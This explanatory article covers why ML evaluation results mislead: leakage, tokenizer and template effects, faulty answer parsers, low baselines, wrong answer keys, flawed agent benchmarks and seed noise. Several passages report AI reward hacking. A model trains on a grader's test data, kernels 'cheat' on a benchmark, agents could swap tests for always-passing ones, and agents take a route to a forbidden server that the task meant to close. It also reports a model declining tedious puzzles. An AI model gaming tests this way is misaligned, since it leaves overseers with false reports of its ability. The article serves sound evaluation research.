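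Simple arithmetic can expose many such results. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds can't have done the full multiplication.

Sakana apologized and revised its results. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the real improvement closer to 10% to 100%, as reported in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels at most about twice as fast, rather than 100 times as fast.

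In the follow-up paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Not all of that difference was due to leakage. Some KernelBench tasks had the same answer for every input, so a kernel could return that answer without doing the calculation. Protecting the memory would not fix this flaw in the task design.

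### Training on the grader's test set

Training on the test data is one of the oldest forms of leakage, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, did it on its own. In a test of its AI research ability, the model had to build a program that predicts future values in a series of measurements. It found the test data that the grader would use and trained the program on them. *Reward Hacking* summarizes the case, which Anthropic describes in the system card, the report that accompanies the model.

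Suppose the task is to predict a shop's daily sales in December from its sales through November. A model trained on the December figures can repeat them almost perfectly, but it will have no such advantage in January. A researcher who looked only at the final score might think the model was excellent at forecasting.

Anthropic checks its test records for cheating and excluded the trials it flagged, so the final scores don't include this trial. It also has people review every trial that gets the maximum score.

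## How do tokenizers, chat templates and answer extraction change a score?

Even when the training code is correct and no answers have leaked, a model's score also depends on the chat template that wraps each question in markers, the tokenizer that turns the text into numbers, and the code that extracts the answer from the model's output. A small change to any of them can move the score by ten points or more.

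### Why a space matters

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, "A" is token 32, but " A" with a space in front is token 317. The model therefore gets two unrelated numbers for the same letter and has to learn separately what each one means.

A leading space can change the score when a program grades multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model gives " B" a probability of 60% and " A" 25%. Because people rarely write "Answer:B", it gives the versions without a space much less, say 0.2% for "A" and 0.1% for "B". A program that looks up the letters with a space picks B, but one that looks them up without a space picks A, based on a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

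Adding a space to the end of the prompt doesn't really fix this, because the space becomes its own token and the model has to continue with a bare "B". In ordinary text the space before a word is part of the word's token, so a lone space token is rarely followed by a letter in the training data. It is more often followed by another space, as in indented text, and the model's probabilities shift accordingly.

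*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared tokenizing the space before the answer letter together with the letter and tokenizing it separately. Joining them consistently gave higher accuracy, by up to 11%, and changed the ranking of models. Large models were affected too. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11% on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

Many models are also meant to receive a special start token at the beginning of every text. If every training text began with one, a text without it is unlike any the model was trained on. The processing of later tokens often depends heavily on the first token, so leaving out the start token can affect the whole answer, though some models tolerate this much better than others. The start token can also be doubled, typically when the chat template includes one and the tokenizer adds another. The model still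 answers, and many programs hide special tokens when they display text, so the researcher sees nothing odd. Printing the first few token IDs reveals both mistakes.

The tokenizer's vocabulary can also contain a fault. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes adding 32,000 tokens, mostly for Indian languages, to a model from Nvidia. One new token, for a space followed by a line break, had bad starting values. The team removed the rule that builds this token, but the tokenizer could still find it by direct lookup. Because the sequence is so common, the token contaminated a lot of English text, although the project was meant to leave English unaffected.

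### The right template, the wrong one and none

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model "What is 17 × 6?" The right template puts the question between markers that open and close the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The model's developers trained it on conversations in exactly this layout, so it writes 102 and then the marker that ends a reply.

If the researcher uses another company's template, its markers may not be in this model's token list. The tokenizer then splits them into brackets and pieces of words, which surround the question in the model's input. The model will probably still write 102, but it may not stop there. If it goes on to generate and answer another question, code that takes the last number in the text will extract the wrong answer.

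Without a chat template, the model receives only the question, as if it were the start of a document. It may answer, or it may write another question, such as "What is 18 × 6?", like the next item on a school worksheet.

Continuing the worksheet is reasonable for a base model, which has only learned to continue documents. A chat version is a base model trained further on conversations. Researchers therefore usually test the chat version in its template and the base model on plain text, often with a few solved examples in the prompt to show what an answer should look like (few-shot prompting).

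Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested both kinds of model both ways on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (chat) | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The template hardly affects the chat versions but lowers the base models' scores by more than 20 points. A researcher who used it for both, for consistency, would conclude that chat training had added 32 points to Qwen2.5-7B. When each model uses its best format, the difference is about five points. Even the higher scores may overstate ability, since Wu and colleagues found signs that these models had seen many of the problems during pretraining.

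### Code that misses correct answers

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 1250, and the answer extraction code looks for the word "Answer", a colon, a space and then digits. The table shows what the code extracts from five correct responses.

| The model writes | The code reads |
|---|---|
| Answer: 1250 | 1250 |
| Answer: 1,250 | 1 |
| Answer: $1250 | nothing |
| Answer: about 1250 | nothing |
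| The answer is 1250. | nothing |

The code marks four of the five as wrong. This kind of pattern often works on all of the researcher's first few examples, because people tend to write it while looking at those examples.

More elaborate checkers fail too. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) describes seven ways that common rule-based math checkers go wrong, such as rejecting correct answers that are badly formatted. Researchers use these checkers both to train models and to test them, so the same mistake can affect both.

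A parser, the code that extracts answers from a model's output, distorts a comparison most when it misses more of one model's answers than another's. Suppose two models each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, but the parser misses 15% of the first model's correct answers and 2% of the second's. If missed answers are marked wrong, the first model scores 59.5% and the second 68.6%.

First model: 0.70 × (1 − 0.15) = 59.5%

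Second model: 0.70 × (1 − 0.02) = 68.6%

The second model seems to be 9.1 points better, although the two are equally good. The difference would also pass a statistical test, since chance would produce such a gap between equal models far less often than once in 1,000 tries.

A parser can hide a real gain in the same way. If a new model answers 76% of questions correctly but the parser misses 10% of those correct answers, the model scores 68.4%, slightly below the second model. A researcher might then drop a method that improved accuracy by six points.

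### One benchmark, three scores

In 2023, people noticed that Meta's language model LLaMA scored far lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. The benchmark was MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs for running the same test.

The benchmark's original program, written at Berkeley, compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM, a program from Stanford, instead uses the model's most probable next word. If that word is "Zygote", the model gets no credit, even if it ranks the correct letter above the other three.

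The leaderboard used a third program, EleutherAI's Harness, which computed the probability of each complete answer, meaning the letter and the text after it. It multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which can put long answers at a disadvantage. Two tokens with a probability of 50% each give 25%, but five tokens with 60% each give 8%. The prompts also differed slightly. HELM's had an extra space, and the Harness left out the line that names the subject.

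| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon comes third on the first two programs and first on the Harness. GPT-NeoX scores clearly above the 25% expected from guessing on the Harness, but barely above it on the other two. Hugging Face points out that someone who had reproduced LLaMA 65B perfectly and tested it on the Harness would think they had ruined the training. The problem would be in the evaluation code, so they could search the training code for weeks without finding it. EleutherAI's community later changed the Harness to match the original program.

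Later that year, Hugging Face removed another benchmark, DROP, from the leaderboard. DROP consists of questions about passages of text, and many of the questions require counting or arithmetic. Its scoring code converted numbers to a standard form, so that 10 became 10.0, but it didn't convert a number followed by a line break instead of a space. A model that wrote a correct 10 and started a new line therefore got no credit. The test also cut off each answer at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12.

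Developers' own scores can be just as hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who measured 65.22% on MMLU for Google's Gemini, where Google had reported 71.8%, although both tests used five solved examples. It adds that many developers publish too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test.

### Seven papers with low baselines

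A low score for the original model makes any later training look better. Chandak and colleagues made this complaint in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a 2025 essay examining seven reinforcement learning papers. In this kind of training, a program usually checks the model's final answers to decide which solutions to reward.

Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a digest of the essay, names all seven papers. *Spurious Rewards* tried random rewards and rewards for wrong answers, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* trained on a single problem. Three papers rewarded models for confidence: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. *Reinforcing General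 Reasoners without Verifiers* trained without a program to check answers, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewarded a model for giving consistent answers.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) caused the most surprise. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 70.8% on MATH-500 after training with random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%. But Graphcore Research's commentary on the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that critics put the original model at 64.3%, and Wu and colleagues got 72.2% from the same model without a chat template. The table shows how much of each gain remains with these higher starting points.

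| What the training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Random responses | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 | −1.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

The last row shows the result of rewarding the model for putting its final answer in LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, whether or not the answer is correct. Many extraction programs look for this command. The score shows no gain over either of the higher baselines.

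These subtractions are rough because they compare a trained model in one setup with an untrained model in another. A better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. Testing both models in the same setup would show whether it does, which is one reason Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs. They concede that comparing a trained model that gets no examples with an original model that gets several isn't entirely fair, but argue that training to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the prompt, which requires no additional training.

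Shao and colleagues got the low baseline by using Qwen's official default prompt, as a popular training framework does, so it wasn't a careless mistake. In the full paper, they tested the untrained model with five prompts, and its score ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. The best prompt was a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team asked whether this was a feature or a bug.

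Answer extraction explains only part of the 19.4-point rise in correct answers. The program could extract an answer from 78.9% of responses with the default prompt and 84.1% with the Latin one, a difference of 5.2 points. The other 14.2 points came from a drop in answers that the program could extract but marked wrong. The Latin prompt had apparently changed how the model solved the problems as well as where it wrote the answer.

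One such change may be how often the model reasons by writing computer code, which it can't run. Shao and colleagues found that it did so in 65% of its responses and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Together, these figures give the baseline:

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% = 49.4%

After training, even with random rewards, the model used code in about 90% of its responses. If its success rates with and without code had stayed the same, its score would have risen to 57.6%, so more frequent use of code explains only about eight of the 21 points it gained.

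*Checking the Checkers* (2026) identifies at least three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards and considers the question open: a quirk of the training method that reinforces a model's existing habits, leaked test problems, and the general strength of the Qwen models. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues keep the reported gains but write that random rewards can produce gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The measured gains therefore don't show that the model learned to reason better.

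### Scoring the same outputs twice

Chandak and colleagues mostly compared published numbers, so they couldn't separate the effect of formatting from other differences. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separated them by storing model outputs from before and after reinforcement learning and scoring the same text with different programs.

On a set of 500 science questions, whether training appears to have worked depends on the program used to extract the answers. For one question about a runner's average speed, the original Qwen2.5-7B ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model ends with a B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct.

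| Program that reads the answers | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Two public programs that read only the box | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's program, which reads the box or a stated answer | +9.8 points |
| Qwen's program, which also finds letters in the text | +1.0 points |
| OpenAI's simple-evals, which looks for a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The last program needs a line that these prompts didn't ask for, so its result mainly shows the effect of a mismatched prompt and parser. Even Lyu's program overstates the gain here, because it misses some answers that the original model wrote on a separate line.

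Lyu compared four pairs of original and trained models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain from training was 22.5 points when public programs scored the outputs, but 4.0 points when Lyu's program scored the same outputs, so about 82% of the larger gain came from a change of format. That share was 77% when Lyu replaced the program with language models that read each response without knowing which model had written it.

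These percentages don't apply to reinforcement learning in general. The share was about 2% for a larger model, with 32 billion weights, trained by a different method, because that model already put its answers in a box when asked. Smaller models solving ordinary mathematics problems boxed nearly every answer both before and after training, so programs that read only the box measured almost the same gain as Lyu's program. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) sorted wrong answers to MATH-500 into format errors and reasoning errors, and also found that format errors were rare for every model it tested, so reformatting answers could not have improved those scores by much.

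The choice of program matters in many cases besides the runner example. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains that public programs computed from the same outputs typically differed by 15 points.

A model's score can also depend on which company runs it. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and each host chooses its own software, chat template and settings. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found differences of more than ten points on the same mathematics exam. Microsoft traced its low score to old software that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. Someone who tested a new method on one host and the baseline on another could easily publish the difference between hosts as an effect of the method.

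### Telling better formatting from better answers

The easiest way to spot a parsing problem is to check the extraction rate, the share of responses in which the program finds any answer. If training raises the score from 50% to 65% and the extraction rate from 70% to 90%, the parser could account for the entire gain. Lyu recommends reporting this rate for the original model, and researchers can measure it before training starts. But an unchanged rate doesn't rule out a parsing problem, because the program may be reading the wrong number, as it did with "1,250".

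Rescoring the stored outputs with a second program takes little extra work and no new training. If the gain mostly disappears, it probably came from formatting. But the second program has to suit both models. In one of Lyu's trials with a Llama model, the training had moved answers to places that Lyu's program didn't read, and its scores showed a 19-point loss.

Reading the responses helps show how much of a gain came from formatting. A researcher can take 50 questions that were scored as wrong for the original model and right for the trained model, and read the original model's responses. If 40 of them already state the correct answer, most of the gain came from formatting.

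The pattern across easy and hard questions is another clue. The false gain in the parser example was

0.70 × (0.15 − 0.02) = 9.1 points

because a parser can only miss an answer that the model got right. On a harder benchmark where both models are right 10% of the time, the same parser would produce a false gain of only 1.3 points. A gain that is large on easy questions and almost vanishes on hard ones therefore fits a formatting change. It doesn't prove one, since a real improvement may also be too small to help with the hardest problems.

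A researcher can also try to get the same gain without teaching the model anything about the task. They can give the original model a better prompt or a few solved examples, or train a copy with rewards for format alone. On their baseline, Shao and colleagues got 13.8 points from format rewards, nearly half of the 29.1 points they got from correct rewards.

Formatting can also make a model look worse than it is. After Raj and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning, its scores fell on questions about passages in Indian languages. The rewards hadn't depended on answering in the language of the question, and the share of answers in English had risen from 8.7% to 91.7%. Accuracy roughly doubled among the answers still in the right script. This suggests that the model could still read the passages, although those few answers may have been to easier questions. A correct answer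 in English is still a failure for a user who reads only Tamil.

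## When a model fails surprisingly, is the test at fault?

A faulty parser, an impossible question, a wrong answer key or a badly designed grader can make a good model look weak. A well-known dispute over a surprisingly bad result began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, fail completely on puzzles above a certain size.

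### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which n disks are stacked by size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

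In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move. A program checked the list, and a single illegal move meant failure. The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The paper suggests that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable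 reasoning".

### Long lists and impossible crossings

One objection was that the answers were too long to write. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, a 12-disk solution fits within the token limit at about 41,000 tokens, but a 13-disk solution exceeds it at about 82,000. Failures at 13 disks or more are therefore not evidence about reasoning.

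But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse there. An earlier version of Lawsen's paper assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. That put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, but readers pointed out that they don't do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and The Decoder reports that it was never a serious rebuttal, although many people shared it as one.

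Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks when they revised their paper. They also pointed out that models usually made their first mistake early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

The objection to River Crossing was more serious. The paper included puzzles with six or more pairs and said that the boat held three people, which makes those puzzles unsolvable. A model that correctly answered "impossible" would have scored zero. The team may not have run the impossible version, because a reader noticed that the original appendix seemed to limit the three-person boat to five pairs. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with six or more pairs. It maintains that the finding holds because most models already failed at three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

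A short program would have settled whether the puzzles had solutions. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, few enough to search in less than a second.

### Models that decline to answer

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi experiment and read the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working through them. This would also explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles.

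Claude Opus 4, a newer model that Apple had not tested, often refused to try. In one of Chan's examples, it called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone" and showed how to solve it with a program instead.

Apple's team kept only responses in the requested format. This filter would probably have removed an outright refusal, but a careless list in the right format would have passed and counted as a failure.

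Suppose a model fails all 25 attempts at the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. Someone reads the transcripts and finds that it declined in 12, ran out of tokens in 3 and made an illegal move while seriously trying in 10. The score is zero, but only the ten attempts with illegal moves show that the model has trouble carrying out the procedure.

Chan concludes that the Apple team probably didn't look at its data very carefully. But Chan reports this behaviour only with nine or more disks, and some models were failing at seven or eight.

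### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both disputed puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, so the model was unlikely to cut it off early. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

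The River Crossing results were very different. When the team used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a combination that leaves very few valid routes. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

Gemini also had little trouble with the puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs. The wording may matter too, since Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when it had a more familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals", possibly because they remembered the solution.

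The Tower of Hanoi failures are real, but a sudden collapse in the score doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are. Its chance of completing the puzzle is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
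| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This fits evidence cited in *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, that such failures often come from mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than from an inability to make one. A constant error rate can't fully explain the failures, though, because Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

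Newer models have the same weakness. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on another task that requires many exact steps. Without tools, each model solved three of 100 problems with 127 steps. At 255 steps, Sol solved one and Opus none. The researchers checked that all these requests had completed, so technical failures didn't cause the low scores. The models' performance was much more stable when they could run code.

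Models are therefore weak at long calculations without tools, but the evidence for a fundamental barrier to reasoning was poor. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) notes that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after Apple's paper, although later research found them using shortcuts on some visual puzzles. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among the open problems that AI agents have since solved.

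### When the answer key is wrong

A model can also be marked wrong for a right answer because the answer key is wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. They estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contained errors, including wrong keys, unclear wording, and questions with no correct option or several. The key for one logic question listed a formula with a redundant pair of brackets as correct, so the same formula without them counted as wrong.

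The worst subject was virology, where 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. About a third had the wrong answer marked as correct (the paper gives both 30% and 33%). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the original virology questions but 93% on the 43 sound ones, which moved it from eighth to joint first among the ten models compared. The new ranking isn't very reliable either, because with only 43 questions, one answer changes a model's score by about two percentage points.

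Wrong answer keys turned up again in 2026, this time for much harder questions. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access.

At first, the team thought Astra had failed several more. They went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. If there were four such errors, for example, the uncorrected score would have been 90% instead of 98%.

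The team also found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted the models' different choices. The one problem Astra failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. No model solved it, and the team acknowledges that the intended solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

If people recheck the answer key only when a strong model disagrees with it, they won't find mistakes that the model and the expert share. Such mistakes are probably rare when the answers are hard to guess, but they are a little more likely here because some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

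*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded results on leading physics benchmarks, also reports near-maximum scores and broken evaluations.

### Why wrong keys matter more for better models

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have wrong answer keys. Suppose also that a model gives the correct answer equally often whether the key is right or wrong, and that its mistakes never match a wrong key.

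| Questions the model really gets right | Score | Answers marked wrong | Of those, actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 620 | 20 (3%) |
| 80% | 76% | 240 | 40 (17%) |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 45 (31%) |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 49 (71%) |
| 100% | 95% | 50 | 50 (100%) |

The faulty keys lower the weakest model's score by only two points, and almost all of its answers marked wrong really are wrong. A perfect model scores 95%, and all its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. Researchers who read a weak model's failures will mostly learn about the model, but they may learn more about the benchmark when the model is very strong.

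### When doing nothing counts as success

Tests of AI agents often have no simple answer key, so a program checks whether the agent has, for example, booked the right flight or fixed a piece of software. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks of this kind. In seven, an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. An overlapping but different set of seven had graders that could misjudge whether the agent had completed the task.

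One of them, τ-bench, tests customer service agents. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking records are unchanged. But an agent that returns an empty response also leaves them unchanged, and it passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. A bug that made the GPT-4o agent crash at the start of every task could therefore raise its score by three points.

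Zhu and colleagues estimated how far this and other faults could distort scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Empty responses pass impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can replace the tests with ones that always pass | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests change the input numbers but not their layout | About 31 points too high |
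| WebArena | The grader accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome) | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could do rather than what agents usually did. The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit too. Website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks (28%), so the agent could have lost 28 points only if it would otherwise have completed all 13.

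Most of these faults raise scores, but faults that lower them may not be rare. An impossible task looks a lot like a hard one, especially when researchers expect agents to struggle.

Zhu and colleagues recommend looking closely at unusual results in trial runs. If agents consistently fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents kept passing one test that required them to make a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach that server directly, without attacking the website. Blocking this route lowered their success rates by 10%.

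## How much of a result can come from the random seed?

A score can change by several points when a researcher repeats an experiment with a new random seed, even when the code, the test and the grader are all sound. The seed is the number that starts the formula a computer uses to make "random" choices, so the same seed should lead to the same choices.

In reinforcement learning, the seed affects the starting weights and the order of the examples, but also which actions or answers the model tries, and therefore what it learns from. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on software for training simulated robots, compares five runs that shared a seed with five that each used a different one, with all other settings the same. The learning curves of the runs that shared a seed coincide, while the others spread widely.

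When a model writes text, the seed affects which token it picks. If the model gives "12" a probability of 60% and "15" a probability of 40%, it will write 12 with some seeds and 15 with others. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the seed has no effect.

Seed luck is noise rather than a bug, but it misleads people in the same way as the data loader bug that repeated "random" crops. A lucky seed raises the score without causing a crash or a warning, and the gain looks like any other.

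### Luck on a 30-question test

AIME, an American mathematics exam that researchers often use to test models, has 30 questions a year. Suppose a model gets half of such questions right on average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the model's true average:

√[p × (1 − p) / n] = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 9.1 points

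Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. About one run in three will be off by more than 9 points. The difference between two independent runs is even less certain:

√(9.1² + 9.1²) = 12.9 points

One model would have to beat the other by about 25 points, or eight questions, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The 9.1-point standard error reflects chance in both which questions are on the test and what the model writes in response. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. With 30 such questions, the standard error is 5.3 points from the choice of questions and 7.5 from the randomness in the model's answers. Averaging ten runs with different seeds reduces the error from the answers to 2.4 points and the total from 9.1 to 5.8. More runs can't bring the total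 below 5.3, because they all use the same questions.

Consistent results across seeds can make a finding look more certain than it is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model gives the same answers every time, every rerun will show the same two-point lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

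### The best of ten runs

Suppose a model's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher tries several changes that have no real effect and runs each one once. The more changes the researcher tries, the better the best one will look.

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
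| 20 | 5.6 points |

A researcher who reports only the best of ten would be reporting a gain of 4.6 points due only to the seed. This can happen without cheating, because it is normal to try ten ideas in a week and write up the one that worked. Rerunning the best one with new seeds usually reveals the problem, because its average should fall back to that of the others.

### One algorithm that looked like two

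In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

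Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so a split this uneven may not be typical. It still shows that five seeds were not always enough, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also criticized published work for reporting only the top few runs, a practice that adds the best-of-ten problem to a small sample.

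### Which reasoning gains survived

The same problem returned when researchers began using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each on the 30-question AIME 2024, the 40-question AMC 2023 and the 500-question MATH-500. It reported a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation on 30 questions shouldn't exceed 9.1 points if a model answers each one independently. In the paper's later tests of ten small models, the standard deviation ranged from 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024 but was never above 1.9 on MATH-500.

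Those later tests evaluated published models with one standard procedure, using ten seeds for each AIME exam. The table shows some models that different teams made by applying reinforcement learning to the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | +2.6 | 22.7% | +0.4 |
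| STILL-3 | 34.7% | +6.0 | 24.0% | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | +7.6 | 27.0% | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | +8.3 | 30.3% | +8.0 |

Even with ten seeds, answer luck gives each of these gains a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They considered only DeepScaleR's gain robust across benchmarks. They attributed the smaller gains on the 2025 exam to overfitting, meaning the training suited the older benchmarks better than new ones. Question luck may also contribute, since the exam has 30 questions a year.

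Other gains held up better. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, depending on the method. Some of that gain may come from formatting, since the base model scores higher without a chat template. Training on worked solutions from stronger models also produced large gains, and these carried over to the newer exam, AIME 2025. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 26.0% on that exam, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from.

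### Luck in the training run

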